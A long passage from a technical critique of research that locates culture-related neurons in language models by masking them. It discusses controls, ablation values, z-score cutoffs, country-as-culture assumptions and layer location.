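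This also means zero is too low a baseline for short answers. If a model that ignored the country could score 30 percent, Gemma-3-12B would have lost 8.4 of its 21.1 points above that baseline, or 40 percent, which is much closer to the multiple-choice figure. The 30 percent is invented, but asking the questions with the country removed would give the real baseline.

The effect of language is harder to assess because the experiment changed the language and the format together. The neurons were identified from English questions, and the model may rely partly on other neurons when it answers in Persian or Korean. Accuracy still fell for every culture. BLEnD has English versions of all the short-answer questions, so running the masked models on those would separate the effect of language from that of format. If the losses stayed small in English, language couldn't be the main reason they were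 small.

### Is there only one such set?

If the model needs these particular neurons, a second search should find roughly the same ones. The search with NormAd's etiquette stories selected 7,989 neurons, of which 1,347 were also in the BLEnD set. The shared neurons make up about a sixth of each set, or 9 percent of the two sets combined.

Two random sets of these sizes would share far fewer:

$$\frac{8{,}087 \times 7{,}989}{1{,}130{,}496} \approx 57$$

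The actual overlap is about 24 times what chance would produce if both sets were spread evenly over the model. Neither set is, so this comparison overstates the agreement. Nearly half of the BLEnD set lies in seven MLP modules. If the NormAd set had the same distribution across layers, chance would produce an overlap of roughly 170 to 240 neurons. The actual overlap is at least five times that large, but the two searches still select mostly different neurons.

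Yamamoto and colleagues then masked each set and its parts. The table gives the points lost. For NormAd, they scored the model on the half of the stories they had held back.

| Neurons masked | Number | BLEnD | CulturalBench | NormAd | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD set | 8,087 | 26.3 | 16.1 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| NormAd set | 7,989 | 16.8 | 9.7 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| In both sets | 1,347 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
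| Only in the BLEnD set | 6,740 | 12.8 | 9.2 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Only in the NormAd set | 6,642 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| In either set | 14,729 | 29.5 | 20.9 | 8.3 | 5.9 |

Masking each set lowers the scores on both benchmarks. Yamamoto and colleagues infer that the same neurons can encode both knowledge and values, and masking the neurons found only with BLEnD does lower the NormAd score by 4.3 points. But masking the neurons found only with NormAd, a separate group, lowers it by about as much, so the model does not depend on a single set of neurons for the etiquette stories. Similarly, the NormAd set and the neurons found only with BLEnD do not overlap, and masking either one lowers the BLEnD score by more than 12 points.

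The search with NormAd works less well, though. Masking the neurons found only with NormAd lowers the BLEnD score by just 2 points. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that this search picks out more irrelevant neurons because NormAd has fewer prompts and a narrower subject.

The effects of masking aren't additive either. Masking the two parts of the BLEnD set separately lowers the BLEnD score by 9.0 and 12.8 points, or 21.9 in total, but masking the whole set lowers it by 26.3. For the NormAd set, the separate drops on BLEnD total 11.0 points and the full drop is 16.8, so about a third of the damage appears only when both parts are masked. On NormAd itself, the separate drops total slightly more than the full drop, but one point is only about 13 stories, so the difference could easily be noise.

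The 1,347 shared neurons show the problem most clearly. Masking them alone lowers the BLEnD score by 9.0 points. Masking them lowers it by a further 13.5 points if the rest of the BLEnD set is already masked, and by a further 14.8 if the rest of the NormAd set is masked instead. Redundancy would produce this pattern, and it means that the effect of masking a group of neurons depends on which others are already masked.

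No one can test every combination of thousands of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied groups of only 12, whose 4,096 subsets can all be tested. The models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and answered questions that require two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from a question about the first step usually changed the answer from Scar to Simba.

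The full group was rarely necessary. Yavuz found two subsets with no neurons in common that each changed the model's preferred answer in 3 of 10 cases in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results. Models that answer only about 60 percent of BLEnD questions correctly are presumably often unsure, so alternative subsets should be common on BLEnD too.

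The scoring method also affects which neurons are selected. Li and Subramani applied two attribution methods to the same tasks in five models, and the resulting sets of MLP neurons overlapped by only 16 percent on average (the number in both sets divided by the number in either). They also found little consistency between questions. Neurons that ranked in the top 10 percent on at least half of a task's questions made up only about 4 percent of the top neurons for a typical question. Even so, masking a task's own set lowered accuracy on that task by about 29 points more than masking another task's set. A set of neurons can therefore matter specifically for a task without being the only set that does, and this is probably true of the culture-general neurons.

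### What the random neurons control for

Masking random neurons shows how much damage to expect just from removing that many. The paper says the random sets are the same size as the culture-general set, but it doesn't mention matching them by layer, module or activation.

If Yamamoto and colleagues drew the random neurons evenly from all the neurons in Gemma-3-12B, the random and culture-general sets would be distributed very differently across the model. About 2,800 of the 8,087 random neurons would be attention neurons, compared with at most 786 in the culture-general set. The random set would have around 110 MLP neurons in each layer, while the culture-general set has 785 in a single layer. Removing those 785, about 5 percent of the layer's MLP neurons, could do damage that has nothing to do with what they represent.

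Activation size is probably a bigger problem. The attribution score multiplies the gradient by the activation, so it favours neurons with large activations. Masking a neuron whose activation is already close to zero changes almost nothing, so random neurons are a weak baseline. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) makes the same point about its own masking tests: "ablation rewards size".

Other researchers have used stricter controls:

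- Huang drew 1,000 control sets of attention heads from the same layers of GPT-2 small as the heads under study. The selected heads had an average effect of 0.41 on the log-probability of the right answer, compared with 0.05 for the matched controls and 0.03 for unmatched ones.
- *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) keeps adding random components until masking them would remove about as much total activation as masking the selected ones.
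- *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares each feature with random ones of similar activation. (Its features come from a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many.) The selected features did more damage than the controls even among those with the smallest activations.

Controls like these don't usually eliminate an effect, and a 26-point drop on BLEnD would very likely remain. They are more useful for testing whether the effect is specific to culture. In Huang's study, the selected heads had a much larger effect than the matched controls on the task used to find them. But the evidence that the selected heads mattered more for that task than for arithmetic was weak (p = 0.078), and it became weaker in a larger run (p = 0.274).

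Ten draws are also too few when the results vary a lot. In Gemma-3-27B, random masks lowered the CommonsenseQA score to an average of 78.40, below the 79.32 with the culture-general neurons masked. The standard deviation was 6.71, compared with 0.60 in the 12-billion-parameter version. Nine draws scoring about 80.5 and one scoring about 59 would give almost exactly these figures, and the same pattern fits CulturalBench, WorldValuesBench and QNLI. One random set may therefore have included neurons that are vital to the model.

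*Calibrated concept profiles* reports that a few random sets hit "load-bearing neurons", and that the spread of results kept growing as more sets were drawn. Masking the culture-general neurons in Gemma-3-27B lowered its CulturalBench score by 11.6 points, but the drop isn't statistically significant, possibly because of one unlucky random draw. A few hundred draws, matched by layer, module and activation size, would give a much better estimate of the usual effect of masking random neurons.

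### Compensation by other components

Even with perfect controls, the drop in accuracy may not equal what the neurons contributed before masking, because the rest of the model can react to the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another layer's effect increased and partly compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar behaviour in models of several families and sizes. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect.

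Compensation can occur without anything in the model detecting the damage and responding to it, according to Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They studied how four models judge statements to be true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Other components constantly counteracted those neurons, in proportion to the strength of their signal. When Ahmad and colleagues weakened the signal, the opposition weakened too and eventually turned into support. A researcher who only compared the model before and after masking would see this as a backup switching on. Of 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 52 behaved this way and 16 did the opposite, reinforcing the main signal.

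If Gemma-3-12B has such counterweights, 26.3 points understates what the culture-general neurons normally contribute to BLEnD. The 13 points above chance that remain after masking also might not come from knowledge stored elsewhere that the model was already using.

One way to check for compensation is to mask the neurons while holding selected later components at the values they had in the normal run. If accuracy falls further than with masking alone, those components were compensating. Freezing all of the later layers would hide the damage along with the compensation, because most culture-general neurons are in the early and middle layers and presumably influence the answer through later ones. Ahmad and colleagues avoid this by measuring one later component at a time, before and after they change the main neurons.

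### Why zero may be the wrong value

A neuron's activation on a question can be split into its average over similar questions and its deviation from that average:

$$n(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Only $\delta(x)$ can carry information about the particular question. Masking removes both the average activation and $\delta(x)$, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads, while replacing the activation with its average removes only $\delta(x)$. Zero is also an arbitrary choice, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), and can put the model in a state far from any it normally encounters.

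Yavuz gives an example of how this can mislead. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, chose between two options for a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The result also held on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. The neurons had nearly the same activation every time, typically around 2.5 and varying by only about 0.1. The model's preference depended on these neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about particular capitals.

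Some culture-general neurons could be like this. They would pass every test that Yamamoto and colleagues ran, as long as the constant signal mattered more for BLEnD than for the control tasks.

Zero isn't always misleading. In Yavuz's two-step questions, values from another question did about as much damage as zeros when applied to neurons selected for their effect when set to zero. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with averages, and their conclusions held. The only way to know is to try other values on the culture-general neurons:

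| Replacement value | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Zero | The constant part and the variation |
| Average over BLEnD questions | What varies between BLEnD questions |
| Value from another question | The original variation, replaced by another question's |
| The constant that does least harm | Only what no constant can replace |

The last option comes from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). It gives the most cautious estimate, since any remaining damage can't come from a badly chosen constant.

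Ahmad and colleagues put these choices on a single scale. Take two matching prompts, and let $m$ be the midpoint between the neuron's activations on them and $\Delta$ the activation on the other prompt minus the activation on this one. Setting the neuron to $v$ then gives a "dose" of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 swaps one prompt's value for the other's. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a question about the UK and 3 on the same question about Iran, so the neutral value is the midpoint, 4. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −4 on the British question, which pushes the activation far past the Iranian value. On the Iranian question it gives a dose of +4, which exaggerates the neuron's usual signal. The same mask can therefore have opposite effects on the two questions,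 and neither effect is the same as removing the information.

BLEnD is unusually well suited to a better test because its questions come in versions that differ only in the country. An experimenter could ask the model about preschool snacks in the UK, include one British and one Iranian answer among the options, and set the culture-general neurons to the values they have when the question is about Iran. If the answer stays the same, the neurons carry no information about the country that affects it. If the model switches to the Iranian snack, they carry enough information to change the answer. That result would also be a first step towards showing sufficiency.

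The test needs its own control, because activation values copied from another prompt can disrupt a model whatever they represent. In Yavuz's two-step questions, activations from an unrelated question also weakened the original answer considerably. Values from a question about a third country, whose typical snack isn't among the options, would show how much of the change comes from disruption, since they don't favor the Iranian answer.

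## Specific to one country, to a region, or to neither

A set of neurons is specific to the UK only if masking it hurts answers about the UK much more than answers about other countries. Even then, questions about the UK might just be easier to disrupt. The best evidence is that masking the British neurons hurts answers about the UK more than answers about Mexico, while masking the Mexican neurons does the reverse.

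### How CULNIG selects a country's neurons

Yamamoto and colleagues selected neurons for eight of BLEnD's 16 countries and regions: China, Indonesia, Iran, Mexico, South Korea, Spain, the UK and the US. For the UK, they began with the same steps as for culture-general neurons, but used only the British questions and passages and kept the top 0.3 percent of all neurons, with no separate cutoffs for MLP and attention. They then compared each remaining neuron's British score with its scores for all 16 places, and discarded the neuron if its z-score was below 0.5.

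The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a score exceeds the average:

$$z_c = \frac{s_c - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $s_c$ is the neuron's score for country $c$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its 16 scores.

In Gemma-3-12B, the 0.3 percent cutoff leaves about 3,390 candidates per country. CountryRC and the z-score together remove only 10 to 38 percent of these, so the final sets range from 2,101 neurons for South Korea to 3,041 for the US. In Llama-3.1-8B they remove 60 to 82 percent, leaving 345 neurons for the UK and 782 for Indonesia.

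South Korea has the largest set in four of the six models but the smallest in Gemma-3-12B. Every country starts with the same number of candidate neurons, so the size of a set shows only how many survive the filters. Yamamoto and colleagues nevertheless take South Korea's large sets as a sign that models have more neurons dedicated to South Korean culture.

The scores aren't quite comparable between countries either. A neuron's score for a country is a sum over that country's questions, weighted by the model's confidence and not divided by the number of questions. A neuron that helps equally with every country's questions will therefore score higher for a country with more questions, or for one where the model is more confident. It could look specific to the UK just because the model is more confident about the UK than about Ethiopia.

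### How lenient a z-score of 0.5 is

In a normal distribution, about 31 percent of values are at least half a standard deviation above the mean. If a neuron's 16 scores followed that distribution, it would pass the z-score filter for about five places. Here is a made-up neuron with a mean score of 5.81 and a standard deviation of 1.29:

| Place | Score | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 9 | 2.48 |
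| Mexico | 8 | 1.70 |
| UK, US and Greece | 7 each | 0.92 |
| The other eleven | 5 each | −0.63 |

The neuron passes for five places. If it also survives the other steps, CULNIG will count it as specific to Spain, to Mexico, to the UK and to the US. (Yamamoto and colleagues didn't select neurons for Greece.)

In the worst case, a neuron can pass the 0.5 cutoff for 12 of the 16 places. This limit follows from Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, which states that at most a share $1/(1+z^2)$ of any set of values can be $z$ or more standard deviations above the mean. For $z = 0.5$, that share is 80 percent. A neuron that scores 6 for twelve places and 5 for the other four reaches the limit, although it would be more natural to describe it as less useful for those four. Only a cutoff above 2.65 would guarantee that no neuron counts as specific to two or more places.

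The z-score also does not reflect the absolute size of the difference. A neuron that scores 5.01 for Spain and 5.00 everywhere else has a z-score of 3.87 for Spain, the highest possible value.

Yamamoto and colleagues chose 0.5 in a preliminary experiment that they don't describe. A lenient cutoff is defensible, since a strict one would discard knowledge that Mexico and Spain share. It suits a search for neurons that matter more to Mexico than to the average country, but it can't show that they matter only to Mexico. That claim depends on the masking results.

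### Which countries lose most

Yamamoto and colleagues masked each set of neurons in turn and ranked the 16 places by how far their BLEnD scores fell, with 1 for the largest drop. They then averaged the ranks over the six models. A mask that affected the places at random would give each an average rank of about 8.5.

| Neurons masked | Rank of the target country | Next most affected | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
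| China | 1.00 | Spain (3.67) | Azerbaijan (5.67) |
| South Korea | 1.00 | China (4.33) | Indonesia (5.33) |
| Indonesia | 1.17 | West Java (2.00) | Nigeria (7.00) |
| Mexico | 1.17 | Spain (3.83) | Indonesia (4.00) |
| UK | 1.17 | Spain (3.17) | US (5.17) |
| US | 1.67 | UK (5.67) | Indonesia and Mexico (6.33) |
| Spain | 2.00 | UK (3.17) | Mexico (4.33) |
| Iran | 3.50 | Indonesia (4.00) | Azerbaijan (4.83) |

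The target country has the best average rank in every row. For China and South Korea it came first in all six models, and for Indonesia, Mexico and the UK it came first in five and second in the sixth. This is good evidence of specificity. The test questions cover topics that weren't used in the selection, and they are all in English, so neurons for the Korean language can't explain the result for South Korea. The results also can't be explained by one country's questions always being the easiest to disrupt, since a different country comes first in each row. The evidence for Iran is much weaker, because Indonesia's average rank is only half a place behind.

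Ranks don't measure the size of the drops, though. A country that loses 10.1 points ranks above one that loses 10.0. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the Indonesian neurons lowers BLEnD scores for every country, and Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that these neurons may help the model with the benchmark task itself. Indonesia can still rank first when such a set is masked. The self–cross gap, which other researchers used for vision-language models, would reveal this problem. Masking random sets of the same size would also help, but Yamamoto and colleagues report random masks only for the culture-general neurons.

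The middle ranks are probably noisy too, because there are about 650 test items per place and many of them repeat the same question with different options.

On CulturalBench, scores again tend to fall most for the target country, but on NormAd there is no clear pattern. Yamamoto and colleagues infer that the country-specific neurons capture less about etiquette and values. They may be right, but NormAd has only about 35 stories per country, so one story changes a country's score by nearly three points and a small effect would be hard to see. CulturalBench has even fewer questions per country, about 27, and the pattern is still visible there, so any effect on etiquette is probably smaller.

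### Do related cultures share neurons?

Yamamoto and colleagues also conclude that related cultures share neurons, and their main example is Mexico and Spain. Masking the Mexican neurons affected Spain second most, and masking the Spanish neurons affected Mexico third most, after Spain and the UK.

But masking China's neurons also hurts performance on Spain second most, though the two countries aren't closely related. Spain and Indonesia rank high under most of the masks, while Ethiopia nearly always ranks low. It is therefore fairer to test whether a place ranks higher under a particular mask than it usually does. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the place's average rank under the other masks, excluding its own.

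| Neurons masked | Place tested | Rank | Usual rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | West Java | 2.00 | 8.5 |
| Spain | UK | 3.17 | 8.5 |
| UK | Spain | 3.17 | 6.2 |
| South Korea | North Korea | 6.50 | 11.7 |
| Spain | Mexico | 4.33 | 8.6 |
| Mexico | Spain | 3.83 | 6.1 |
| China | Spain | 3.67 | 6.1 |
| South Korea | China | 4.33 | 8.7 |
| China | South Korea | 10.83 | 9.9 |

Spain's second place in the Mexican row is weak evidence, because masking the Mexican neurons moves Spain up by 2.3 places, about as much as masking the Chinese ones does. The reverse result is stronger evidence, because masking the Spanish neurons moves Mexico up by more than four places. The two Koreas also support the claim, as do Spain and the UK. China and South Korea support it in only one direction. Masking South Korea's neurons hurts China much more than usual, but masking China's hurts South Korea slightly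 less than usual.

The averages for whole regions are less convincing. With Spain's neurons masked, the other European countries have an average rank of 5.67, compared with 9.44 for places outside Europe. For China, the figures are 8.76 for the rest of Asia and 9.21 elsewhere, and for Indonesia they are 8.97 and 9.00. Yamamoto and colleagues count all three results as support. Indonesia's tiny difference depends entirely on West Java, which is part of Indonesia. Without it, the Asian average is about 10.1, so the rest of Asia is less affected than places outside Asia. Part of the problem is that "Asia" here runs from Azerbaijan to Korea and covers many cultures.

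Even when performance drops for related countries together, this may be because they have the same answers. Myung and colleagues counted the words that BLEnD's answers had in common for each pair of places. The three pairs with the most overlap were Indonesia and West Java, the US and the UK, and Spain and Mexico. For example, four annotators from Indonesia and four from West Java named badminton as the most popular indoor sport. A neuron that makes "badminton" more likely would help with both, whether or not it has any connection to Indonesia. Distant countries can have the same answer too. When annotators named a popular weekend activity with a child, going to a park was the most common answer, or tied for most common, in the US, the UK, China, Spain and Mexico.

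To separate these explanations, an experimenter could divide the test questions about Spain into those with the same answer as in Mexico and those with a different one. If masking the Mexican neurons hurts performance only on the first group, the neurons support particular facts that are true in both countries. If it hurts performance on both groups, they probably support something broader about the Spanish-speaking world. It would also help to count the neurons that the two countries' sets share, since Yamamoto and colleagues infer the sharing from the damage alone.

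There is some independent evidence that models represent similar countries similarly. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, averaged a model's internal state over many prompts about each country. Across 43 countries, the distances between these averages correlated with distances in the World Values Survey at 0.34 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.28 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.52 in Qwen-3.5-27B. These correlations are modest, and they concern how a model represents countries, not which neurons it needs to answer questions about them.

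### Is a country a culture?

BLEnD mixes countries and regions. It has separate entries for Indonesia and the Indonesian province of West Java, while it covers India only through the state of Assam and Nigeria only through its north. CULNIG's z-score treats all 16 entries as separate cultures, so if a neuron helps equally with Indonesia and West Java, its high score for each lowers its z-score for the other. The neuron still easily passes the cutoff of 0.5, but a cutoff strict enough to keep the cultures' neuron sets from overlapping would discard it.

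The "correct" answer for a country also comes from a small group of people. Myung and colleagues typically had five annotators per question, sometimes all from one locality, and the most popular answer received 3.16 votes on average. Annotators could give several answers, and for British street food, kebabs, burgers, and fish and chips got two votes each. The multiple-choice questions use the answer with the most votes, so a "UK neuron" may be one that helps the model choose an answer that two or three British people gave.

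Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, measured how much such answers vary within India. They asked five people from each of five regions about everyday life, and accepted an answer for a region only if at least four of the five agreed. All five regions had an accepted answer on 132 questions, and the answer was the same in every region on only 52 of them (39.4 percent). The accepted answer for a game played at harvest festivals was jallikattu, a bull-taming sport, in the south and kite flying in central India. Food and festivals, which are also BLEnD topics, had the least agreement of the eight subjects.

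The criterion was strict, since "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers, and any two regions agreed on 60 to 68 percent of the questions both had answered. Still, one set of "India neurons" would hide a lot of variation and would probably favour some regions over others. When Madhusudan and colleagues asked eight models about India without naming a region, all of them chose answers from central and northern India more often than chance.

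The best-known objection to treating countries as cultures comes from research on values. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies that used Geert Hofstede's four dimensions of culture, which include individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Only 16 to 21 percent of the variation was between countries, and the rest was within them. Occupation, divided into just seven categories, accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance of unequal power. On values like these, a lawyer in Shanghai may have more in common with a lawyer in Manhattan than with a construction worker in the same city.

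Taras and colleagues don't extend this conclusion to every aspect of culture. They say country may be the best available grouping for language and customs, and that the two lawyers would still differ in their food and traditions. Country labels are therefore easier to defend for BLEnD than for WorldValuesBench, although the Indian results show that food and festivals can vary widely within a large country.

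There is a good practical case for country labels. Schools, laws and media often stop at national borders, as Taras and colleagues acknowledge. These determine many of the facts in BLEnD, such as when children start school. Averages can also separate countries quite well even when a person's country is a poor guide to what that person believes. Suppose the variance of some value is 1 between countries and 4 between individuals in the same country, so that 80 percent of the variation is within countries. The average of 100 people from one country will typically be within about 0.2 of the national average, while countries typically differ by more than 1.

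Minkov and Hofstede (2012), in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, found a similar pattern in survey data from 299 regions in 28 countries. When they grouped the regions by their values, regions of the same country tended to end up together. Regions can be a useful unit too. *Is "regional culture" a meaningful concept?* applied a similar approach to 60 regions of Russia and found that they differed in meaningful ways, including in how individualistic they were.

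BLEnD's questions are about what is common in a country, so a national label is a workable approximation for most of them. The label works less well where the most common answer depends on the region, and it doesn't justify treating the answer as true of any particular person. Arif and colleagues similarly treat their own country profiles as preferences that vary between individuals.

### What "Iran neurons" might be

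Neurons labelled as one country's can also affect results for others, as Iran's do. Masking them affects Iran most, followed by Indonesia, Azerbaijan, West Java, Nigeria and Algeria. These are the five other places in BLEnD with mostly Muslim populations (the Nigerian entry covers only the north). Their average rank is 5.6, compared with 10.4 for the remaining ten, and each ranks higher than it usually does. The geographical comparison doesn't show this pattern because it groups Nigeria and Algeria separately from Iran.

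The "Iran neurons" may therefore be partly neurons for Muslim-majority societies. This is only a hypothesis, since it comes from looking for a pattern after seeing the results. The reverse test doesn't support it, as Iran has an average rank of 11.50 when the Indonesian neurons are masked.

The neurons don't seem to act as a general signal for Iran either. Yamamoto and colleagues examined the top-scoring neuron in Gemma-3-12B on questions where the model gave the right answer a probability above one half. It scored positively on only 38 percent of the Iranian questions and also scored highly on questions about Azerbaijan.

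The masking results support the claim that these neurons, as a set, matter more for BLEnD's questions about Iran than for its questions about most other places. They can't show that the model uses the neurons only for Iran. They also can't show that the model would lose what it knows about how life differs between Tehran and a Kurdish village, because BLEnD has one entry for the whole country. Questions about narrower subjects would make a more informative test. Iran and Azerbaijan both celebrate Nowruz, the new year in spring, while Ramadan matters in all six places. If masking the Iranian neurons hurts answers about Ramadan everywhere but not answers about Nowruz, the label "Iran" is wrong for those neurons.

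## Layer location, storage and training

Different ways of finding culture neurons have so far led to different layers, which we wouldn't expect if models kept their knowledge of everyday life in one part of the network. Yamamoto and colleagues found culture neurons mostly in shallow to middle MLP layers, while Namazifard and Galke found them mostly in the upper layers. Zhao and colleagues describe their location in vision-language models in more than one way.

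### Which layers?

Gemma-3-12B has 48 layers, numbered 0 to 47. Seven MLP modules, in layer 7 and layers 9 to 14, contain 3,880 of the 8,087 culture-general neurons, or 48 percent. These neurons are distributed similarly in the other five models that Yamamoto and colleagues studied, and so are the neurons that CULNIG identifies for China.

Namazifard and Galke used CAPE, their activation-based method, and found both the language neurons and the culture neurons of Llama-3.1-8B in the upper layers. Llama-2-7B had a second group near the bottom. When Yamamoto and colleagues ran CAPE on Gemma-3-12B, the Chinese neurons it identified were again in deeper layers than those CULNIG identified, so the conflict isn't only due to differences between models.

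Zhao and colleagues write in their introduction that culture-sensitive neurons concentrate in the middle to late layers, but their detailed results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, show clusters in the first layer and in layers 6 to 8, with few neurons deeper in the model. They later summarize the pattern as early to middle. The location also depended on the selector. ConAct selected neurons fairly evenly across the middle and late layers, while mean activation difference selected few from layers 15 to 18.

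### How the selection method affects location

Yamamoto and colleagues found neurons in different layers depending on how they combined each neuron's scores across tokens. Taking the maximum selected neurons in the shallow and middle layers. Taking the mean or the sum, on the same model and questions, selected neurons mainly in very shallow and very deep MLP layers. Masking the neurons selected by the mean or sum did far less damage than masking those selected by the maximum, so the maximum is evidently better at finding neurons that matter. But the comparison also shows that the layers where neurons are found can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the model.

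Taking the maximum over tokens may also favour earlier layers for a reason unrelated to culture. In the last layer, an MLP neuron can affect the answer only at the position where the model predicts it, because no later attention module can bring in information from other tokens, so the neuron's gradient at every other token is zero. In layer 10, a neuron can affect the answer from any of the prompt's dozens of tokens, so the maximum is taken over many more nonzero scores. If the scores were pure noise, the largest of 80 would average about 2.4 standard deviations above zero, while a single score would average zero.

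This can't be the whole explanation, because masking CULNIG's neurons seriously reduces performance on cultural questions, and because noise should favour the very first layers at least as much as layers 9 to 14. But noise could still have pushed some neurons in late layers below the cutoff. To test this, a researcher could select the same share of neurons within every layer, then mask one block of layers at a time and compare how much performance drops.

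CAPE is probably biased towards the upper layers. Yamamoto and colleagues cite research in which multilingual models first convert their input into a representation shared between languages, then process its meaning in the middle layers, and finally convert the result back into a particular language. A neuron that helps produce German words in this last step would fire often on German text and rarely on Russian text. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore suggest that CAPE's neurons mainly respond to patterns of tokens. The results of Zhao and colleagues are roughly consistent with this. They kept all the questions in English and found no general concentration in the upper layers, although they also used different models.

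Other studies have pointed to still more locations:

- *YaPO* (2026) describes copying internal states from prompts that name a country into prompts that don't. In Gemma-2-2B, a model with 26 layers, this identified layer 15 as the most culturally relevant.
- *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) reports a similar experiment on names from mythology in 18 models. Copying the running vector from a prompt about one culture into a prompt about another changed which name the model preferred most often in the last quarter of the layers, with a median peak 89 percent of the way through.
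- In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025), internal states for different languages began to merge in the middle layers on general exam questions, but stayed apart until later layers on BLEnD. The best layers for steering a model towards local answers also differed from the best layers for transferring knowledge between languages.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because the methods measure different things. Near the end of the network, the running vector contains a nearly finished answer, so copying it should change the answer regardless of the layer at which the model looked up the name. CULNIG's neurons could still have made an essential contribution thirty layers earlier. The question of where culture is located in the model is therefore too vague to have a single answer.

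### Needed is not the same as stored

Suppose that a made-up neuron in layer 20 supplies the answer "cookie" to the question about British preschool snacks. It fires when the running vector contains signals for "UK", "preschool" and "snack":

$$m = \max(0,\; u + p + s - 2.5)$$

With all three signals at 1, the neuron in layer 20 has an activation of 0.5 and adds a vector that favours "cookie". A neuron in layer 9 supplies the signal $u$ for "UK". Masking the layer 9 neuron reduces the sum to 2, so the layer 20 neuron no longer fires and the model loses that neuron's support for the right answer. A third neuron, in layer 30, might only strengthen whichever answer is already ahead.

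Masking any of these neurons could make the answer wrong, and all three could have high attribution scores. But only the neuron in layer 20 connects British preschoolers with cookies. The one in layer 9 routes information, and the one in layer 30 amplifies a result. CULNIG's control prompts will probably remove some routing and amplifying neurons, but not all of them.

The highest-scoring culture-general neuron in Gemma-3-12B, for example, is a query dimension in layer 15, so it can only redirect attention. It may be important for finding the right information, but it can't be a memory entry of the kind Geva and colleagues described.

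Yamamoto and colleagues nevertheless argue that this neuron encodes particular concepts. They reason that a general signal for "this is a cultural question" should help with most questions, but this neuron has a positive score on only 29 percent of the questions that the model answers with a probability above one half. The other culture-general neurons they examined have positive scores on 20 to 30 percent.

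This is reasonable evidence against a universal cultural switch, but it doesn't rule out routing, because a neuron could route information for some questions and not others. The low percentages are also a little strange, because the score is a maximum over dozens of tokens, and at least one token should nearly always have a positive score. Saturation might explain them. When the model is almost certain of an answer, the gradient may be so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

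*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to separate some of these roles for attention heads. The experiment blocks the connection between a person's cultural identity and a cultural item, such as the Holi festival, in two kinds of prompt. The first presents a scenario in which the model should treat people of different backgrounds differently. The second directly asks whether an Indian person, a Cambodian person or neither is most associated with Holi. If blocking the connection affects only the scenario, the heads probably control whether the model uses its knowledge. If it also affects the direct question, they probably help retrieve that knowledge. A similar pair of prompts would be useful for studying CULNIG's neurons, although it couldn't show whether neurons that help retrieve a fact also store it.

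### Does location predict where editing works?

Researchers have often looked for stronger evidence of storage by editing a model. If a fact is stored in particular weights, changing those weights should be a good way to change the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J already got right, such as which city the Space Needle is in.

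They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original internal values at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of that answer's probability returns. They then replaced the fact with a false one using ROME, which changes the down projection of a single MLP layer.

Locating a fact through tracing barely helped predict where an edit would succeed. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). Across the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

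Tracing had little variation to explain, because ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. But they also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing and strengthening a fact, where the layer explained much less of the variation. Tracing still explained at most another 3.2 percent. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," and that an edit in one layer can override information the model has accumulated in others.

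They still think tracing shows where a model's internal states carry a fact, but they treat this as a separate question from where an edit works best. The experiments covered only simple facts in English and two models, neither larger than six billion parameters.

Editing can also mislead in the other direction, by seeming to give excellent evidence for a location when edits elsewhere can work just as well. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) started with 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads, chosen because they seemed to encode truthfulness. A standard edit to these heads made the model's answers more truthful and worked much better there than on random sets of 16 heads. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set, the random sets were often just as good. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found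 five that each worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

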